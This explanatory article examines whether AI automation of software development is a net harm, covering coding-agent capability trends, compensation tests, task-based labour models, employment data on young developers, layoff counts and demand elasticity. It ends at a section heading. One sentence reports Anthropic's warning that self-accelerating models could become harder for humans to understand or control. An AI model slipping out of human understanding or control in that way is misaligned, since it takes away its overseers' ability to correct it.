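# Would automating software development be a net harm? Job loss, redistribution and new occupations

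## What is the argument that society could tolerate losing programmers' jobs?

AI systems now do a large part of software development, especially writing code, and people disagree about whether society would be better off if they did all of it. One answer draws on welfare economics, which compares gains and losses across a whole population. On this view, programmers will lose jobs and income, but everyone who uses software will gain more from cheap software than the programmers lose. Society can therefore tolerate the loss if it either shares the gains with the people who lost or finds them other work.

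The same argument would apply to translators or accountants. Programmers are a good test case because automation has advanced further in their work than in most other office work, and because they have a lot to lose.

### The occupation and the machines

American software developers held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median pay was $135,980 a year in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, and nine in ten developers earned more than $82,460. Multiplying the number of jobs by the median pay gives a wage bill of roughly $234 billion a year. The mean would give a more accurate total, but this estimate indicates how much income automation could move from programmers to other people.

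Much of a developer's job is finding out what a customer needs, settling the security requirements, designing the pieces and how they fit together, and documenting the system for whoever has to maintain it, rather than typing code. The Bureau lists "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code, as a separate occupation with a lower median pay of $100,390, though people commonly call both groups programmers. The Bureau also expects the number of developer jobs to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, so the occupation's disappearance is a hypothesis, not part of the official forecast.

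Coding agents are AI models that take an instruction in ordinary language, read the existing code, change it, run the program and correct their own mistakes until it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes half of the time. In March 2025 the best horizon on its tasks, most of which involve software, was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

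Success half of the time is a low bar for an employer, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check. The models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary office work also seems to be harder for them than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam (2026), compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

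The trend on METR's own tasks is less in doubt. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In at least one company that builds the models, agents already write nearly all the code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or give a figure for how much of the code goes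 into use without human changes. The value of the code surely grew much less than the amount. Anthropic also still has engineers, who direct and review the work.

Anthropic's research and development has moved the same way, but more slowly. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with humans supervising.

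So far, the effect on the American job market as a whole has been much smaller than these figures might suggest. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that the number of coders was still growing, though about 3 percent a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, chose coders because they expected any large effect of generative AI on jobs to appear there first. More than a third of the queries in an early sample of Claude's use concerned the tasks of computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4 percent of the workforce. In economists' terms, coders have high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do, or already does, much of their work.

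### Three premises and their critics

Taken apart, the argument that society could tolerate the loss of these jobs has three premises:

1. The gains from automating software development exceed the losses.
2. Transfers of money, or new jobs, can make the people who lose whole.
3. Society will in fact provide those transfers or jobs.

If all these premises hold, nobody has to end up worse off and many people end up better off, so it is hard to see what complaint would remain. People who expect a net harm (losses that outweigh gains, by some stated way of adding them up) usually doubt one of these premises. They often misunderstand each other because they don't say which one.

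People doubt the gains for several reasons. An engineer may think that AI-written code needs so much checking and repair that it saves little. An economist may suspect that firms adopt machines that are barely cheaper than the people they replace. Others point to harms that payroll savings don't reflect. Some software developers build AI, and Anthropic itself warned, in the announcement that Huamani covered, that models which speed up their own development could become harder for humans to understand or control.

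Other critics reject the claim that money or new jobs can fully compensate programmers who lose their work. Some argue that a job also provides status, company and the use of a hard-won skill, none of which money can replace. Others expect the new jobs to be short-lived, because machines that have learned to program will learn the new work too.

Political pessimists may accept the argument so far, including that there would be enough money to redistribute, but object that the people who have it are under no obligation to hand it over. Programmers who lose their jobs also lose their bargaining power, which leaves them poorly placed to demand a share.

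Some people can accept every premise of the argument and still deny that the premises settle the matter. Strict believers in free contract think a programmer has no more claim on the public than any other seller whose customers find a cheaper supplier, so they consider the loss tolerable whatever society does next. Others object from the opposite side that other people's savings cannot make up for one person's ruined career.

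### What automation does to the demand for workers

Whether programmers who lose their jobs find others depends partly on how automation affects the demand for labour in general. In *A World Without Work*, the economist Susskind (2026) describes two opposing forces. Machines substitute for people in the tasks they take over, but complement people by raising demand for their work on the tasks that remain.

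Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which includes software. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital. This displacement effect, taken alone, always lowers the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. But automation also lowers costs, so people buy more and demand rises for the tasks that humans still do, which is the productivity effect. Other technologies create new tasks that people do better than machines. This reinstatement effect raises both the labour share and the demand for labour.

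The quantity they follow is the wage bill, everything that employers pay for labour:

wage bill = value added × labour share

In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose a hypothetical industry has $100 million of value added and people do 60 of every 100 tasks, so the wage bill is $60 million. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the labour share falls to 50 percent. Value added would then have to rise to $120 million, a productivity effect of 20 percent, to bring the wage bill back to $60 million. If automation raises value added by only 5 percent, the wage bill falls to $52.5 million. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines did, the labour share returns to 60 percent and the wage bill rises to $63 million, higher than at the start.

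Acemoglu and Restrepo state plainly that a technology can raise productivity without raising the demand for labour. But looking only at the tasks that machines take misses reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers. Programming is an example, since they list software development, database design and computer security among the tasks that computers created while replacing clerks. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. For the three decades before 2019, however, they estimate stronger displacement and considerably weaker reinstatement than in the preceding decades, together with slow productivity growth. New tasks have kept appearing, but at a varying rate, and the model does not guarantee that they will appear in time.

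The three effects concern total demand for labour, so they give only limited support to the argument about programmers. If the wage bill recovers because hospitals hire more nurses, that benefits the economy and perhaps next year's school-leavers, but it may do very little for a 50-year-old database engineer.

Counting only the jobs that machines take is an example of what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is permanently lost to people. The phrase was first used to rebut people who hoped to cure unemployment by shortening the working day. The usual counterexample is farming, which employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Mass unemployment did not follow, because other industries grew and hired people.

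Susskind calls his reply the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". He agrees that cheaper production creates more work, but argues that people need not be the ones to do it. His example, as HRM Online relates it, is satellite navigation, which today makes human drivers better at driving. Once cars drive themselves, it will make the driverless cars more efficient instead, and if cheaper travel leads to more journeys, the extra journeys will need no drivers.

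The reply is a serious one for programmers, because cheaper software may lead firms to order so much more of it that programmers stay busy. Crane and Soto treat this as an open empirical question. Yet even a tenfold rise in the demand for code would employ no programmers if agents wrote and checked all of it. Technological unemployment, in which technology removes jobs faster than displaced workers find others, can happen even when the amount of work is not fixed, if the new work comes slowly or goes to machines.

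### Could the winners pay the losers?

Even if some programmers lose their jobs, automation could still be worthwhile overall under the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Cost–benefit analysis still relies on it. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

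Suppose, to illustrate the test, that a hundred programmers each earn $100,000 a year, for a total of $10 million a year. AI can do the same work, and competition passes the whole saving on to the software's buyers.

| What happens to the programmers | Cost of the AI | Buyers save | Programmers lose | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All find jobs at $60,000 | $2 million | $8 million | $4 million | gain of $4 million |
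| Half find jobs at $60,000, half never work again | $2 million | $8 million | $7 million | gain of $1 million |
| All find jobs at $60,000 | $7 million | $3 million | $4 million | loss of $1 million |

We can reach the same totals by comparing what society gains in output with what it uses up. The buyers have the same software as before. Producing it now uses $2 million worth of chips, electricity and engineering, and frees a hundred people to do other work. If their new pay reflects the value of what they produce, that work is worth $6 million, so society gains $4 million. If half of them never work again, the new output is worth only $3 million, and the gain shrinks to $1 million.

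With AI at $2 million, the change passes the test even though nobody has paid a programmer anything. The main objection to the test is that compensation doesn't help the losers unless someone actually pays it. A programmer whose income has fallen from $100,000 to nothing still can't pay the rent, even if software buyers could have afforded to help. The economist Amartya Sen put the objection as a dilemma. If the winners do pay, everyone can see that nobody has lost, so the test is redundant. If they don't, it is unclear why the losers should accept that society has improved.

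Defenders of the test, including Hicks, answer that a society makes many changes of this kind, and that a person who loses from one will gain from most of the others, so nearly everyone should gain overall across a lifetime. The argument is decent when losses are small and fall more or less at random. It is weaker for the loss of a career that took ten years to build, and weaker still if the same technology goes on to automate the occupation that the programmer has just retrained for.

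Passing the test shows that the gains exceed the losses, but not that society will share the gains. It does not even show that full compensation is possible, because transferring money has costs and people lose more than money. Suppose a fifth of every dollar raised is lost to administration and to the economic activity that taxes discourage. To deliver $4 million to the programmers who took worse jobs, the government must raise $5 million, which the buyers' $8 million gain easily covers. To deliver the $7 million that programmers lose when half never work again, it must raise $8.75 million, which is more than the buyers gained.

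The test also gives a dollar the same weight whoever has it. A common alternative is to assume that equal percentage changes in income matter equally to everyone (formally, one adds up the changes in the logarithm of each person's income). The result then depends heavily on who receives the $8 million. If a million households on $50,000 a year save $8 each, their gains are about three times the losses of a hundred programmers who each drop from $100,000 to $60,000. If software prices stay where they were and the same $8 million goes as profit to 80 shareholders with incomes of $1 million a year, who get equal shares, the programmers' losses are between six and seven times the gains.

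The example also holds the quantity of software fixed, although people would buy more at a lower price, which would add to the gains and might keep some of the programmers in work. It puts no value on leisure, but a 63-year-old programmer who retires a little early may lose much less than the salary. It leaves out distress and the months spent searching for the $60,000 job, which would add to the losses. Finally, it treats the whole price of the AI as resources used up, when any part that is profit for the AI company should be counted as a gain.

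### When firms gain and society loses

In the last row of the table, the AI costs $7 million and society ends up $1 million worse off. Firms would still adopt it because it is cheaper than the $10 million they pay their programmers. But society as a whole gains only if the AI costs less than the $6 million that the same people could produce elsewhere. Firms would therefore profit from any AI that costs between $6 million and $10 million, even though it would leave society worse off. If half of the programmers would never work again, this harmful range starts at $3 million.

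Economists call automation "so-so" when a machine is just good enough to replace a worker but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, so-so automation displaces as much labour as any other automation, but the productivity effect that should offset the fall in labour demand is small. The invented industry in which value added rose by only 5 percent was an example. Acemoglu and Restrepo think so-so automation is especially likely where the replaced workers were already cheap to employ and the technology is only marginally better.

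A fall in labour demand does not by itself make society worse off. In a textbook economy, even so-so automation raises total output a little, while shifting income from workers to the owners of capital. The table shows a loss because the programmers were also earning $40,000 more than anyone else would pay them.

If pay moved freely, the gap between private and social gain would mostly close, because the programmers could keep their jobs by taking a pay cut. At $69,000 each, they would cost $6.9 million, undercut the AI and still earn more than they could elsewhere. Buyers would save $3.1 million at the programmers' expense, and society as a whole would lose nothing. But employers seldom cut a whole staff's pay by almost a third, since the people they most want to keep would be the first to leave. Taxes on wages widen the gap further, because a firm that replaces an employee saves the tax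 along with the salary, but the government loses that revenue.

It is uncertain how far programming fits this pattern, because developers' high pay has opposing effects. Their median pay of $135,980 is far above that of the workers Acemoglu and Restrepo have in mind, so the savings could be very large, and an AI that did the job for a fifth of the cost would be far from so-so. But highly paid workers also tend to face a large pay cut in their next-best job, which widens the range of AI prices at which firms gain and society loses. Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer doesn't settle the question, because it measures neither the value of the software nor the cost of the agents and their human reviewers.

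The answer may also change with time. An AI that costs $7 million at first may cost $2 million a few years later. Society's early loss would then have led to a larger gain, and the programmers whom firms dismissed at the start would have borne that loss.

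## How many programming jobs has AI removed so far?

Nobody has counted the programming jobs that AI has removed, and no American government agency tracks job losses caused by AI. Economists can only compare the number of jobs that exist with an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. Those comparisons suggest that firms employ fewer of the youngest software developers than they did in 2022, mainly because they hire fewer. The total number of people who code for a living is still rising, though more slowly than before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, because interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended in the same year.

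### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time workers at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by AI exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could help with or take over each occupation's tasks. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes housekeepers and construction labourers.

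The data for workers of all ages together show no sign of mass displacement. Employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

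The 19 percent is a relative figure, so it overstates how many young people have no job as a result. If someone who would have become an accountant becomes a nurse instead, employment falls by one in the exposed occupations and rises by one in the others. This widens the gap between the two groups, although nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent.

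Firms reduced these jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations quit or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations.

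Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, even for new hires. Pay cuts could in theory save some programmers' jobs, but so far employers seem to have adjusted hiring rather than salaries. The pay data exclude bonuses and company shares, which make up much of what many highly paid developers earn, so some pay cuts could be hidden.

These figures are not specific to programmers. The 19 percent also covers occupations such as bookkeepers and receptionists, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, their estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups barely changes. Their appendix charts developers separately by age, and their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates that series monthly in its *Canaries Dashboard*. As of October 2026, the dashboard shows large declines since November 2022 among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest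 groups and growth among older developers. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026) reports a fall of about 20 percent among the youngest developers, but measures it from 2024.

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the ADP sample in November 2022. If the same share of America's 1.7 million developers were that young, a 20 percent fall in their employment would mean about 25,000 fewer jobs. This is a rough estimate, since developers may be younger or older than the average worker, but it suggests a loss of tens of thousands of jobs rather than hundreds of thousands.

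### How solid is the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these patterns as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused. One problem with a causal reading is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

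Education is a bigger problem because exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that made graduates harder to employ would look like an effect of AI. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed groups changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in other ways. Its figures differ slightly from the 19 percent because they come from firms the researchers could follow back to 2018 and leave out the three middle groups.

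| What the comparison holds constant | Gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so holding education constant may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

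The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. So the survey casts more doubt on claims about young workers in general than on claims about young programmers.

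### The number of coders

Crane and Soto studied coders of all ages. They used a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation from one to five, and counted every occupation rated above a cut-off of just under 2.8. These include computer programmers, database administrators and web developers, along with some mathematicians and physicists. The database has no programming rating for software developers, so they added that group after checking how developers describe their own duties. Their definition covers about 5.7 million people, more than three times the number of software developers.

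Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by almost 5 percent a year. Since then it has grown by about 1 percent a year. Some of this slowdown could reflect hard times in the industries where coders work, so Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Suppose 60 percent of coders work in an industry whose workforce grows by 2 percent and 40 percent in one whose workforce grows by 5 percent. The number of coders would then grow by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 percent. If it grows by only 1 percent, the 2.2-point shortfall must come from something that affects coders in particular.

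Coder employment fell behind this benchmark by about 1 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 4 percent a year afterwards. The difference is the estimate of 3 percentage points a year. Over three years, a loss of 3 percent a year on 5.7 million jobs comes to roughly 500,000 jobs that would otherwise exist.

Crane and Soto explicitly decline to say that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, and it would be a mistake to say so. There were more coders at the end of the period than at the start. Many of the people who would have filled the missing jobs probably found work in other occupations, perhaps using their coding skills under another title. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive. Some firms may have stopped hiring before AI saved them any work, because they expected it to replace programmers soon.

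The figure is fragile even as an estimate of missing jobs. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their results lost statistical significance, although nearly all stayed in the same direction. The evidence on timing is also mixed. The shortfall grew large only in mid-2024, which would make sense if firms took a while to trust the technology, but a statistical test for sudden changes in trend placed the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that this break reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. They found no consistent slowdown in the occupations that use AI least, however, which suggests that the change wasn't common to all occupations.

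The two estimates, 25,000 and 500,000, are far apart because they cover different workers and use different baselines. The first compares the number of the youngest developers with its past level. The second covers workers of all ages in a much larger set of occupations, and compares their number with a benchmark that kept growing.

### Studies that find no clear effect

Other economists have looked for an effect of AI on jobs in general and found little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several of their studies. The Budget Lab at Yale compared occupations in the monthly household survey that the government uses to measure unemployment, and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up that allowed for existing differences between occupations found the same.

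In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as in the United States, with young workers faring worse than older ones in occupations exposed to AI. But this pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were replacing young workers, one would expect them to fare worse in firms that encourage its use. However, encouragement is an imperfect measure of AI use, since many people use chatbots without it. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't.

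Massenkoff and McCrory, of Anthropic, looked at unemployment instead and found no clear rise among exposed workers. Unemployment is a poor measure of a hiring slowdown among beginners, because the government's survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point out that a study can miss a real effect on employment if its estimates are imprecise and people don't use AI very much. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and said that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2 percent,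 which is hard to distinguish from changes with other causes.

Meng and Chen calculated how much employment would fall for each hour of AI use in that worst case. An hour with AI saves about 22 minutes, or 0.36 of an hour, so the worst-case response is 0.36. They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that the largest response the data could not exclude was 0.39. A similar exercise with another study that had found no clear effect gave a limit of 0.45, against a worst case of 0.35. Neither set of data therefore rules out the worst case.

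The same data are also compatible with no job losses at all. Meng and Chen's limits depend on assumptions, chiefly that workers' hours with AI are proportional to their occupation's exposure, and they settled some details of their method after seeing the results. But they argue convincingly for their main point, that "no clear effect" in these studies does not mean "no effect". The uncertainty is large, since two percent of the work of about 158 million employees is the work of about 3 million people.

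### Interest rates, the pandemic and other rival explanations

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain the especially steep fall in entry-level hiring well. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and made investment more expensive, including investment in software that pays off years later. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and allowing for this sensitivity leaves the gap for young workers unchanged, as the table above shows. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

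Interest rates probably still explain some of the decline. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found a 12.4 percent decline in the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

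Over-hiring during the pandemic explains the slump in the technology industry better than it explains the fall in coders' share of the industry's jobs. Employment in industries with many coders grew by 4.7 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, and has shrunk by about 1 percent a year since. Crane and Soto found that it is now close to its pre-pandemic trend, so AI may not be needed to explain the decline. But if firms had hired too many people in general, they would have let coders and their colleagues go in similar proportions, and coders' share of the jobs would not have fallen. The firms might have hired too many coders in particular, but then one would expect the total number of coders in late 2022 to have been far above its pre-pandemic trend, and it was close to it.

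A tax change at the same time made developers more expensive to employ in the short run. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for research and development, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. Studies have found conflicting effects on research spending, and nobody has shown how many programming jobs the change eliminated. It may well have contributed to the losses among developers, though it can't explain those among young customer service workers.

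Remote work could especially hurt beginners, because they learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for the fall in the junior share of hiring in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their test on the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall, even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, and it isn't clear which result is closer to the truth.

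Offshoring is the hardest of these explanations to test for programmers. If a firm closes a junior position in Seattle and opens one in Bangalore, American payroll records look the same as if AI had taken the job. The losses among tellers and receptionists, whose work is hard to move abroad, suggest that offshoring doesn't fully explain the losses across exposed occupations. But people can develop software from almost anywhere, so that evidence is of little help for programmers. None of these studies directly measures how many programming jobs moved abroad.

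The best evidence that AI did play a part is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not consistently in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Young people's employment also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. Interest rates, schooling and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

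AI therefore likely accounts for some of the missing jobs for young developers, but probably for few of those that disappeared in 2022 and 2023. The models were much weaker then, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in occupations exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

### Why layoff announcements are a poor measure

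News reports about AI and jobs often rely on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

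These figures don't count programmers separately. The employers that blamed AI in November included insurers and consumer product makers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). No one has checked that the cuts took place or that AI was the reason. Some are planned for years from now, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent through automation by 2030.

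The monthly figures also vary far more than the technology does. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce swings like these. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, notes that total announced cuts from January to October were 44 percent lower than a year earlier. So AI's growing share of announcements up to October partly reflects a fall in cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that total cuts then rose by 71 percent in November to 75,321.

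Employers in New York must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if AI was a cause. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report learning from the state that only Nespresso had ticked it by late May 2026. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2 percent. The share of layoffs attributed to AI in Challenger's national count is about a hundred times higher.

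Neither number is trustworthy. A chief executive cutting costs may tell investors that the company is adopting AI rather than admit that it is short of money. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial trouble. On a government form, companies may instead understate AI's role, since ticking the box brings attention and no obvious benefit.

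Narayanan and Kapoor examined several well-known layoffs attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, which owns Snapchat, blamed AI for about 1,000 job cuts, but these followed an investor's campaign for lower costs. About 150 of the cuts were in its augmented reality division and covered many different roles, whereas AI would be expected to threaten programmers across the whole company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied it. Narayanan and Kapoor are not neutral, since they argue that AI won't replace software engineers, but the facts about Block and Snap do make the companies' explanations look doubtful.

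Layoffs may be due to AI even when it has not taken over the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Workers cut in anticipation still lost their jobs because of AI, or at least because of what their employers believed about it. These cuts are the worst kind in terms of net harm, because the workers bear the loss at once and the savings that should outweigh it may never arrive. Firms may also dismiss people to pay for AI. Challenger's chief revenue officer told CBS News that companies were moving money out of staff budgets even where AI was not doing the work.

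A more basic defect of layoff counts is that they leave out people who were never hired. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, most of the effect will never appear in a layoff announcement.

### Job postings and official projections

Job postings should reveal a hiring slowdown sooner. The job site Indeed's index of American postings for software developers peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and rose to 78.1 in October 2026, according to International Business Times. The latest figure is about a third of the peak, but 28 percent above the low. Another firm, Extern, counted about 174,000 open postings for software engineers in October, up from 139,000 in July.

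Programming job postings haven't fallen in step with improvements in AI. They fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, when the models could do only short pieces of a programmer's work, and have been recovering since mid-2025, while coding agents improved faster than ever. This suggests that the end of the pandemic boom was the main cause of the crash. AI could still have had an effect, since the recovery might have been stronger without it. Postings are also an unreliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

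The content of the jobs is also changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to classify the tasks listed in 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 by whether AI could do them much faster. From the third quarter of 2023, the average posting contained fewer such tasks. About 52 percent of the decline came from firms that advertised fewer of the kinds of job exposed to AI, and 39 percent from firms that advertised the same kinds of job with different tasks. Employment figures by occupation miss the second change, because no job is lost when a firm keeps its ten developers but wants them to review code and talk to customers, whether that is good or bad for the developers.

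The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 7 percent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this occupation was shrinking long before ChatGPT. The Bureau counts software developers separately, as a much larger group, and expects their number to grow by 10 percent, or about 170,000 jobs.

These forecasts look ten years ahead in a field where the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every few months, so they could easily be wrong in either direction. The growth forecast for developers will come true only if demand for their work grows faster than the amount each developer can do with AI.

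## Does cheaper software mean fewer programmers or more?

If AI halves the labour that a piece of software takes, programmers lose work only if customers respond by ordering less than twice as much. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal, because people put cheap steam power to so many new uses. Demand for programmers' labour could rise in the same way.

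### The basic calculation

Suppose that programmers' pay is the only cost of software and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. If programmers become g times as productive, the price falls to 1/g of its old level. With an elasticity of e, customers then buy g^e times as much. Each piece of software takes only 1/g as much labour, so the labour needed changes by a factor of

g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

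Suppose productivity doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much software and firms need 0.71 times as many programmers. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much and the number of programmers stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and firms need 1.41 times as many programmers.

Bessen (2018) points out in *AI and Jobs* that faster progress creates jobs faster when the elasticity is above 1. A tenfold rise in productivity would more than triple the number of programmers at an elasticity of 1.5, and cut it by about two-thirds at an elasticity of 0.5. So we can't tell from the speed of AI progress alone whether programmers will lose out.

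The calculation overstates the demand for programmers in some ways. It leaves out what software firms spend on servers, offices and sales staff. If programmers account for half of the cost, doubling their productivity cuts the price by 25 percent, not 50. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by only 54 percent while each piece of software takes half the labour, so the number of programmers falls by 23 percent. The number would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.4.

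The result is the same if programmers are the whole cost but the seller keeps half the saving as profit. If programmers are half the cost and the seller also keeps half the saving, the price falls by only 12.5 percent and the number of programmers falls by 39 percent.

How much these corrections matter depends on who employs the programmer. About 40 percent of coders work in computer systems design and related services, according to Crane and Soto, and much of that industry is contract work. Contractors mostly sell labour and compete for customers, so the simple calculation probably fits them fairly well. A bank that writes its own software is its own customer, so it gets the whole saving. The simple calculation fits worst at a firm with few competitors that sells millions of copies of one product, because its price depends little on its developers' hours.

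### Cloth, steel and cars

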